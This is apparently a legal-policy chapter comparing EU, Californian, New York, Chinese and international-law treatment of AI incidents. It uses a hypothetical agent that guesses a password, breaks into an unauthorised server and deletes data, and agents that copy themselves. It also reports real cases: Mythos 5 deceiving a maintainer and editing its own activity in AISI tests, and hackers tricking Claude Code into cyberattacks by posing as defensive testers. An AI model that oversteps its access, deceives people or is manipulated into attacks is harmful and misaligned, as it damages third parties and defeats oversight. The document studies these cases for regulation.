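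The prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act are the closest thing the EU has to red lines. The bans apply to what people do with a system, and most cover placing it on the market, putting it into service and using it. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use, so selling such a system is not in itself a breach. That ban also has exceptions, such as searching for abducted people.

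Two new bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One covers systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The amended Act sets a different test for each party:

- A provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name, breaks the rule if the system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider has no adequate safeguards.
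- A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system for the purpose of producing such material.

If a company sells an image editor with no filters and an advertising agency uses it for swimwear posters, the company is in breach but the agency is not. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm that lawful use of a badly protected system is allowed, and that a deployer who produces a forbidden image by accident has not broken the ban. If the agency instead bypasses good filters to undress a model in a photo, the agency is in breach, and the company probably isn't, as long as it corrects the misuse it learns about.

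This is the most useful drafting in the Act for anyone writing a red line, because it forbids one result and then states separately what each party must have done. A similar rule on self-copying would still leave a difficult question about Marram, whose original model might copy itself only after somebody adds an adapter. The tribunal would have to decide whether an adapter that took only an afternoon to train, but has a large effect, is a "significant technical modification".

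The deployer's test also excludes private individuals, because the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A teenager who makes such a picture of a classmate at home would instead be dealt with under criminal law.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. If Quayside had a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine would be €280,000.

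### When a customer becomes the provider

Apart from the bans, most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. These include safety components of certain products, and systems used for sensitive purposes such as education or the administration of justice. The provider has most of the duties, but under Article 25 a deployer, distributor or other company takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

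Quayside's repair agent looks like an ordinary system because the amended Act defines a safety component by its intended purpose, and the recitals exclude tools that only improve efficiency or automate work. But if a water company used the agent to keep its pumps from failing dangerously, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights or code.

Quayside would then no longer count as the provider of that system, though it would have to cooperate with the water company. The 2026 amendments specify that cooperation includes documentation, warnings about known failures and access for testing, and they add fines for refusing. Quayside can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the manual would be enough, and the water company would then have the provider's duties without any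 right to Quayside's help.

These rules have little practical effect so far. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that lawmakers have delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### One third of the original compute

A separate chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose models. Their providers must document each model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

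In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains that safeguards count as ways of managing systemic risk but cannot remove a model from the systemic-risk class. When classifying a model, the EU looks at what it could do without its filters, even if every product built on it has them.

The guidelines also address when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, which the Act leaves open. In principle, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

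Suppose Marram trained its 100 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token:

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The limit for a modifier is a third of that, or 10<sup>25</sup>. If Quayside's repair records contain 20 million tokens, its fine-tuning takes about

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

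That is 0.00004 percent of the original compute, and training only an adapter takes somewhat less. To become a provider by this test, Quayside would need to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens, more than 800,000 times as many as it has.

If a modifier does not know how much compute training the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. For other general-purpose models it is 10<sup>23</sup>, the level at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose.

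| Original model | Limit if the modifier knows the compute | Limit if it can neither find out nor estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Marram's, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, systemic risk | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| A smaller one, 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, no systemic risk | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

A modifier who doesn't know the figure faces a lower limit in both cases, by a factor of ninety in the second. This is sensible, because otherwise modifiers would benefit from not asking. It also means that developers of open models can help their users by publishing the figure.

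A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the law presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too, and the company takes on all the duties that go with it, including notifying the Commission.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines state that few modifications may meet the test at present and call it primarily forward-looking. The test works well for sparing small companies paperwork, but using it to find whoever made a model dangerous would nearly always lead to the wrong party, since a small fine-tune can be enough to make a model dangerous.

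### The same change by different hands

The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. When the original provider continues to develop its own model, the Commission treats everything after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Marram had trained the repair adapter itself, the result would have counted as the same model, and Marram would have had to keep assessing its risks. Because Quayside trained it, Marram has no clear duty to assess the adapted version, and Quayside has no duties as a model provider. The adapted model has no provider of its own, and the law can regulate it only as part of Quayside's system.

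Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it says that control over the weights may be an important factor.

Quayside could also become a model provider without doing any training. Suppose Marram first released its model outside the EU and clearly excluded its use in the EU market. If Quayside then built the model into a service and sold that service in the EU, the Commission would consider Quayside the model's provider. A line in Marram's licence can therefore have much the same legal effect as fine-tuning the model on 17 trillion tokens. Quayside would be answerable for a model that cost $200 million to train, which it might not be able to document or test properly.

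### Which office opens the file

In the EU, whether a duty applies to a model or a system also determines who investigates. The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most systems. But the 2026 amendments make the AI Office solely responsible for a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model, with exceptions such as law enforcement. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

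The AI Office is therefore mainly responsible for ChatGPT, and a national authority for Quayside's service. If that authority were investigating a high-risk system and could not get information about Marram's model, it could ask the AI Office for help. The Office would then have 30 days to supply the information it considered relevant. An agent that copies itself in one night would finish well before that deadline. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division of responsibility complicates jurisdiction over agents and may delay intervention.

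The Act divides remedies in the same way. A national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes a disagreement about how far European rules affect models elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell identical weights everywhere and vary only the documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for safety training, which alters the weights, than for filters, which a company can switch on by country.

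### California: the company behind the largest models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It regulates far fewer companies than the EU does. The act defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Marram's model, trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, counts as a systemic-risk model under EU law but not as a frontier model under SB 53.

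The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the main run and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model crosses the threshold after the main run ends. This is better than counting only the main run, because developers now do a growing share of training afterwards.

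The rule is less clear when two companies share the training. Suppose Marram did the main run and another company did the reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who trained a frontier model and who used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, even though the finished model is a frontier model.

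A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

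Training a model triggers SB 53, which imposes duties on the company. Those duties scale with the company's income, so a laboratory that has spent billions but sold little would escape the heavier ones. The law resembles the hybrid Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

### A single incident

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

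- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The meaning of "single incident" could decide a case. If forty copies of an agent each did $30 million of damage on the same night, the $1.2 billion total would be catastrophic if counted as one incident, but forty separate incidents would each fall far below the limit. A common cause, such as a shared adapter, would be a good reason to count the damage as one incident, but the statute contains no test for this.

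SB 53 also addresses the argument that the surrounding software was to blame. It does not count harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This excuses a developer whose model was merely running inside a faulty product, but it would not excuse one whose model initiated an attack, even if the attack also required someone else's command-line software.

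Most kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophe has happened. The exception is when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report this unless it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

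This clause comes closer to a red line on behavior than anything else in the three regimes because it requires no injury or human wrongdoing, but it is narrow. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a software maintainer and edited its earlier activity. AISI had designed the exercise to measure hacking ability, so the exemption for evaluations might not apply. But the model deceived an outsider, and the systems belonged to AISI, so its actions probably did not subvert Anthropic's own controls. If a model deceived Quayside in the same way, the clause would not apply, because Quayside is not a frontier developer.

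California lawmakers also chose to rely mainly on developers to detect and report their own incidents. A developer has to notice the deception, decide that it shows greater catastrophic risk, and report it. Members of the public can report incidents too, but few of them could see a model disabling its developer's monitoring.

### New York's detour through distillation

New York's legislature passed a different version of this idea, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set its threshold for developers at $100 million spent on computing power, instead of using revenue. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It therefore partly regulated families of models, including distilled models whose weights look nothing like those of the original.

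Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it close to California's law. It applies from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The earlier distillation clause is still a useful example for drafters because it sets a minimum cost, although it would not have covered a dangerous student model that cost $4 million.

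### China: services for the public

Chinese regulators have added AI rules in stages, starting with services. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on "deep synthesis" (generating or altering text, images, sound and video) in January 2023 and interim measures on generative AI in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for all of them.

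A provider of recommendation services has to file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service can shape public opinion or mobilize people. The deep synthesis rules extend this requirement to "technical supporters", the companies that supply technology to deep synthesis services. The generative AI measures treat a company as a provider even if it only offers access through a programming interface. They therefore still cover a Chinese developer that leaves the app to another company, if the developer offers a service to the public in China. The measures do not cover research or purely internal use.

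In China, public generative services that can shape opinion need both a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, a provider with its own model submits it to a review that includes its pass rates on harmful-content tests. An app that calls an already filed model can follow a lighter procedure by registering with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing, and local offices had registered 105 apps that year.

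The Chinese arrangement resembles a type rule in reverse, because one successful test of a model makes compliance easier for every app built directly on it. This applies only if the app uses the model that passed. If Quayside fine-tunes a filed model, it is no longer simply calling that model, and the rules seem to require a separate review of the adapted version. China has published no threshold equivalent to the EU's one third. Its approach is therefore stricter for small companies than the EU's, and it makes more sense for safety, because a brief fine-tune can undo what the original review established.

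The TC260 committee's 2024 standard also required providers building on someone else's base model to use one filed with the authorities. AlienChat, which ran on overseas models, would have failed that requirement if it had still been operating.

Responsibility nevertheless stays with the service's provider, as in the AlienChat case. Under the generative AI measures, a provider whose service produces illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report it, and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Of the three regimes, only China's explicitly links misbehavior in a service to fixing the model's weights. This duty suits a company that runs its own model, but a company that uses someone else's model through an interface can only add a filter or close an account, because it cannot retrain the model.

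China has recently extended its rules to more parties. Since September 2025, services that generate synthetic content have had to label it, platforms that spread it have had to check for labels, and app stores have had to ask developers for their labelling materials. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The reporting duty and the fine apply whether or not AI was involved.

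### One attack under three laws

Suppose, as before, that Quayside has fine-tuned Marram's open model. Its agent is maintaining the shipping company's booking site when a supplier's server fails. Nobody has given the agent access to that server, but it guesses a password, logs in, deletes files to free space and restarts the machine. The booking site comes back, but the supplier loses data worth €2 million. Nobody is hurt. Suppose the same thing happens in Europe, California and China.

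In the EU, Quayside provides an ordinary system, and providers have to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems. Quayside also used far too little compute to count as a model provider. Marram is a model provider, and its model has systemic risk, so it must report relevant information about serious incidents, including serious harm to property, to the AI Office. It is uncertain whether this duty covers an incident involving somebody else's fine-tune. Marram is the only company that might have to report, but it published the model as a file and may never hear about the attack.

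The Commission could fine Marram for neglecting its own duties, for example if it never tested the model for hacking. It could also order Marram to withdraw the model, though this would not remove copies already downloaded. Quayside's service is harder to remove. The Act's ordinary procedure requires a finding that the system broke one of the Act's rules, and the procedure for systems that obey the rules but are still dangerous covers only high-risk ones. General EU law on market surveillance also applies to AI systems and may provide another way to remove the service if it presents a serious risk.

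California's SB 53 does not apply to anyone in this case, because Marram used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train its model. If Marram had used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and earned $600 million last year, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish and follow a framework. It would still have nothing to report, because the €2 million in damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold and the agent did not deceive anyone at Marram. SB 53 also gives officials no power to withdraw a model.

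In China, a repair agent for businesses probably isn't a service to the public, and it has little capacity to shape opinion, so no filing would be needed. That leaves cybersecurity law, which would require the supplier, as operator of the damaged network, to report the loss if it was serious enough, and would let the authorities penalize Quayside if it had neglected its own security duties.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Chinese rules |
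|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Perhaps Marram | Nobody | Probably the victim, if the loss is serious enough |
| Who can be fined | Marram, for neglecting its own duties | Nobody | Quayside, for poor network security |
| What officials can withdraw | Marram's model; Quayside's service only with difficulty | Nothing | Quayside's service, if it counts as public |

If an AI agent broke into a stranger's server and destroyed data, the three best-known sets of AI rules would contribute little to the case. Ordinary law still applies in the EU, California and China. The server's owner can sue, and prosecutors can charge anyone who intended the break-in.

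Small changes in the facts would change the outcome considerably. If Marram's licence had excluded the EU, Quayside would be the model's provider there and would itself have to report the attack. If the customer had been the water company, and the high-risk duties were already in force, the company would have to report a serious disruption of the water supply within two days. Before telling the authorities, it would also have to avoid altering the agent in ways that could spoil the investigation.

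### Conduct that falls between the rules

A failed attack is even less likely to trigger any of these rules than the attack on the supplier, which caused damage. The EU counts an incident as serious only if harm has occurred, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that neither the EU's regime nor SB 53 requires near misses to be reported. Mythos 5's attempt became a near miss when the open-source maintainer refused its malicious code, and it is public because AISI and Anthropic chose to disclose it.

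The AI Act also leaves a gap around testing. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests "in real world conditions", which it describes as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic's unreleased research model broke into an outsider's system during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. That incident does not fit easily into either category, because nobody intended a real-world trial but the victim was real. The Commission's view that a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with its main training run would support applying the systemic-risk duties anyway, but that view is in tension with the Act's exemption for work done before release.

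Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's problem with agents lies in its assumptions, not only in missing clauses. The Act assumes that a regulator can define a system's boundaries when it is deployed, that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company has a clear role. They describe a version of Claude that, after some improvements, ran a vending machine much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An assessment in Anthropic's offices would not have covered this new environment, which included staff who enjoyed manipulating the system.

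They also note that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know. A rule that relies on providers to disclose problems does little when each company knows only about its own part of the system. In the repair case, Marram knows how the model was trained, Quayside knows what it added, and only the shipping company knows that it wrote "whatever happens".

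Companies may also exploit gaps in the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It sorts avoision by whether a company tries to leave the AI Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or move into a less regulated category. Companies have a considerable incentive to do this, since by some estimates compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for a single system or model.

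One of their examples is a human veneer. The Act covers machine-based systems with some autonomy, so a company might add a person who nominally approves each step and argue that the result is not an AI system. Quayside, for instance, could have a night clerk click "yes" on every command. This argument should fail, because the Act's definition allows "varying levels of autonomy" and the model would still choose what to propose. The clerk might help Quayside more in California, where an autonomous cyberattack counts toward catastrophic risk only if it lacked meaningful human oversight. A court would have to decide whether the clerk's approval met that standard.

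They illustrate the use of categories with Chrysler, which imported a vehicle as a passenger car, saving tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under easier environmental rules. AI companies could do something similar with the one-third test. If three firms in turn each add training worth 20 percent of Marram's original compute, they add 60 percent in total, but no single modification exceeds a third. The guidelines do not explain how to treat such a chain. Since one third is only indicative, the Commission could still rely on its underlying test, which is whether the model has changed significantly.

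Several of these gaps arise because each regime attaches its incident duties to a particular class: high-risk systems, models above a compute threshold, or services to the public. A small company's agent can fall outside every class and still do serious harm. One remedy would be to require any business to report when its agent enters someone else's system without permission, whatever the agent's class and whether or not it does damage. The business running the agent holds the logs, so it is usually the first able to discover the intrusion. This duty would have required Quayside to report the break-in under all three laws.

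## Which state answers when an AI breach crosses borders

A red-line treaty would bind governments, so a complaint under it has to be against a state. In Quayside's case, Marram trained the model in one country, Quayside adapted it in a second, and the servers were in a third. If the owner of the machine that received the duplicate lives in a fourth, that country's government can complain about any of the other three, but it has to say what each state it accuses did wrong.

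The default rules come from the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Courts regularly apply its articles on state responsibility even though they are not a treaty, and many of the articles restate customary law that binds every state. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) has the full text.

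### Breach plus attribution

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if two things are true. Some action or omission must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's obligations. Attribution is the step that treats conduct as the act of a state, and three routes matter most for AI:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as a ministry, an army unit or a city council.
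- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Adoption is rare, but Iran adopted the conduct of the militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it.

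None of the routes mentions software, so a complainant has to attribute the conduct of whoever ran the AI to a state, and then argue that the AI's act was part of that conduct. This should be fairly easy when a state organ ran the AI, because Article 7 makes a state responsible even when its officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It would be strange to exempt a ministry because a program it ran, rather than an official, had acted outside its instructions.

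### Effective control

Most AI developers are private companies, so a complainant would usually have to rely on Article 8. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped plan their operations. The ICJ held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the contras' own abuses in general. To hold the United States responsible for the abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

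The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), "overall control" of an organized armed group, meaning that the state helped to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying for them. The International Law Commission's commentary plays down the disagreement, since the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide only which rules of war applied. The ICJ kept to effective control in its 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica.

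Marram's government would not be responsible for the self-copying under either test. Even if it had given Marram a tax credit, bought half its output and licensed its data centers, it would have done less for Marram than the United States did for the contras. Owning Marram would not be enough by itself either, because international law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. The complainant would have to show that the government used its control to bring about this particular act, and nobody had asked for the copying.

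The rule also gives governments a reason to outsource. If a ministry runs a repair agent on its own network and the agent attacks a foreign server, Article 7 probably makes the attack the state's act. If the ministry hires Quayside to do the same job and gives it lawful instructions, the state does not generally assume the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully, according to the commentary. The complainant would have to show that the attack was incidental to the job or that the ministry had effective control of the operation. A red-line treaty should close this gap by treating any agent that works for a government as the government's own.

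### When several states are involved

A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law. Article 16 requires that the helper knew the circumstances and that the act would have been unlawful for the helper too. Under the commentary, the helper must also have intended to make the act easier. A country that rents data centers to a foreign ministry is therefore not responsible if the ministry secretly uses them for an attack. A state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act is responsible for the whole act, not only for its help, according to the United Nations commentary on Article 17.

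Article 16 applies only when one state helps another commit a wrongful act. If Quayside alone is at fault, no state committed the main wrong, so Marram's government is not responsible under Article 16 for assisting it.

Where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets the injured state bring a claim against any of them, but it cannot recover more than it lost. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru, where phosphate mining ruined much of the land. Nauru sued only Australia. The ICJ let the case go ahead without deciding whether Australia would owe the whole sum or a share. Australia then settled the claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

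A state may be able to complain of a breach without having suffered a loss. Under Article 48, if a duty protects a collective interest of a group of states, any member of the group can demand that the breach stop. This suits red lines, since an agent that copies itself to an empty server may cross one without harming anyone.

### What a careful state must do

A state can be at fault for failing to prevent a harmful act that was not its own. The duty it breaches is called due diligence, and *Corfu Channel* (1949) is the classic case. Two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. Because Albania kept a close watch on that coast, the court concluded that nobody could have laid them without its knowledge.

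The court said that a state's control of its territory does not prove that the state knew what was happening there. But a foreign victim usually can't collect evidence inside that territory, so the court allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

The country that hosts Quayside's servers would probably be in breach only if it did nothing after learning that the forty repair agents were still copying themselves. It had no reason to watch them, and the copying was over in a night. A treaty could make it much easier to prove that a country knew by requiring hosting companies to report such incidents to their government within hours.

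A state that has approved an activity beforehand has greater duties, according to a 2011 advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Companies need a state's sponsorship to mine the international seabed. Nauru had sponsored one and worried that an accident could cost more than it could pay. The Chamber advised that a sponsor must do its utmost to make the company comply, including by passing and enforcing suitable laws. The standard rises with the risk of the activity, and precautions that were once adequate may become inadequate as knowledge improves.

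A state that let companies publish weights in 2023 without testing how easily fine-tuning could make the models unsafe was hardly careless by the standards of the time. After the experiments on emergent misalignment, the same policy would be harder to defend.

The chamber also declined to set a lower general standard for poor countries, because companies might then look for sponsors "of convenience". But it accepted that a diligent sponsor is not liable, even if the company causes a disaster and goes bankrupt. If Quayside's government had required thorough testing and Quayside had forged the results, the stranger would have no claim against the government. The chamber suggested that a trust fund might cover such losses, and such a fund would be worth copying.

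How far these rules apply online is somewhat uncertain. According to Macak (2016), consistent state practice confirms that international law, including the law of state responsibility, covers cyber operations. States disagree more about due diligence. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm.

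### Treaties that skip attribution

States can agree on special rules, which take precedence over the 2001 articles under Article 55. Several treaties make a state answer for private companies without proof that the state controlled them.

**Space activities.** Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. The state must also authorize and continuously supervise the company, and it is responsible for the company's breach of the treaty even if it did not order the conduct. A similar rule for AI would make Quayside's state answer for Quayside's agents as if a government agency ran them. The rule's weak point is that the treaty does not define "national", which could mean the state where Quayside is incorporated, the state where its engineers work, or both.

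The Liability Convention (1972) makes "launching states" liable for damage caused by their space objects. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so one satellite can easily have three or four. For damage on the ground, their liability is strict and also joint and several, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

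In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and cleanup and claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. The debris had mostly landed in wilderness, so the claim was largely for finding and removing it. The stranger in Quayside's case would face the same kind of cost, since a duplicate can be expensive to remove even if it leaves the machine undamaged.

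For AI, the launching states could be the states where the model was trained, hosted and deployed. The stranger's government could collect its whole loss from Quayside's state, which would then have to recover the other states' shares itself. The victim would not have to work out whether the adapter or the original weights caused the copying.

The analogy is weakest at the launch, because a rocket takes off once while anyone can start a published model again and again. A launching state also keeps that status for the life of the satellite, even after a sale to a foreign company. If training counted as the launch, Marram's state would be liable indefinitely for adapters it knew nothing about, and would probably respond by forbidding companies to publish weights. Some people would welcome that ban, but states should decide on it openly when they negotiate a treaty, not bring it about through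 a liability clause.

**Flag states.** Every ship is supposed to sail under one flag. The flag state has jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, inspects it, and must investigate if another country reports a problem. The AI counterpart is a state of registration, normally the one where the deployer is incorporated. A complainant would then have only one state to contact. But shipowners can often choose a flag with light rules, although the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and state. Quayside could register its agents abroad even more cheaply, since it has no physical vessel to alter. One proposed remedy is an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, so that a country's lax oversight would hurt every company registered there.

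**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties and its own inspectorate, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*. Article VII of the convention obliges each party to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, to pass criminal laws to that effect, and to apply them to its own nationals abroad. If a chemist makes nerve gas in a garage, the state is not automatically in breach, but it is if it never made this a crime.

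An AI version would require every party to ban unapproved self-copying by companies on its territory and by its own companies elsewhere. If Quayside ran its agents at home, its home state's ban would cover it both as a company on its territory and as one of its own. If it moved them abroad, the ban would still cover it on the second ground. A complainant could easily prove a state's breach by checking its laws and enforcement record. The drawback is that a state that passed a good law and enforced it honestly would owe the victim nothing when a company broke it.

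*The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) cites Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives as a sign that the industry is building its own controls. A company can do this work well, but it is not accountable to any other country if it fails.

| Model | State that answers | What a complainant must prove | Main gap |
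|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Incorporation or deployment | The company's activity broke the rule | "National" is undefined |
| Liability Convention | Training, hosting and deployment together | Damage, and a link to the system | Nothing to claim without damage |
| Flag state | Registration, usually incorporation | The state neglected its supervision | Cheap registers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Territory and nationality | The state lacked a law or did not enforce it | A diligent state owes nothing |

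The best combination would probably make the state of deployment responsible for the company that chose the tools, much as space law makes states responsible for private activity, because that state has authority over the company. The other states could have narrower duties. Marram's state would have to require tests before release, and the host's state would have to cut off a dangerous system once somebody reported it.

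### Britain's tests on an American platform

The AISI incident is unusually easy to attribute to a state. AISI is part of a British government department, so running the agents was Britain's act under Article 4, even though nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders.

The facts could still have been hard to prove. The agent that attacked the open-source project used Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI noticed because its own security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor. An American investigator who began with the malicious code on GitHub might never have traced it to a British government machine.

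Breach is harder to establish. The United States could say that Britain violated its sovereignty, because the agent tried to corrupt software on an American platform. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, only the older ban on intervention. France and several other countries disagree. Intervention requires coercion in matters that a state may decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy, and pressing a volunteer to accept some code is not coercion of that kind. Under existing law, the incident was probably Britain's act but not clearly a breach of any international obligation.

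A red-line treaty would change this. If it forbade states to let their AI attack outsiders, even an attempted attack would breach it, and Britain could not use the maintainer's refusal as a defence. Britain might argue that it never intended the attack. The 2001 articles take no general position on intent, so whether that argument succeeded would depend on the red line's wording.

The remedies for a breach would be to stop it, promise not to repeat it, and repair any damage. AISI has done much of this unprompted. For example, it worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had contacted.

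An American company trained the model, not the US government, so the United States has no responsibility under Article 8. Anthropic's mistakes in training Mythos 5 would not reduce the reparation Britain owes, because Article 39 reduces reparation only for the fault of the injured state or of the person on whose behalf it claims, and Anthropic is neither.

Under the space model, by contrast, both Britain, as the state of deployment, and the United States, as the state of training, would be liable for any damage. But the Liability Convention does not cover harm that a launching state does to its own nationals. So if the maintainer was American, the US government could claim from Britain, but the maintainer would have no claim under the treaty against the United States.

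If a private firm had run the tests, there would be little basis for holding a state responsible. A private firm did run the exercises in which Mythos 5 entered a security company's live database. The conduct was similar and the harm greater, but under the default rules it was not attributable to any state.

### The campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the attacks as defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each attack. It said with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. China denied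 involvement and said it opposes and acts against hacking.

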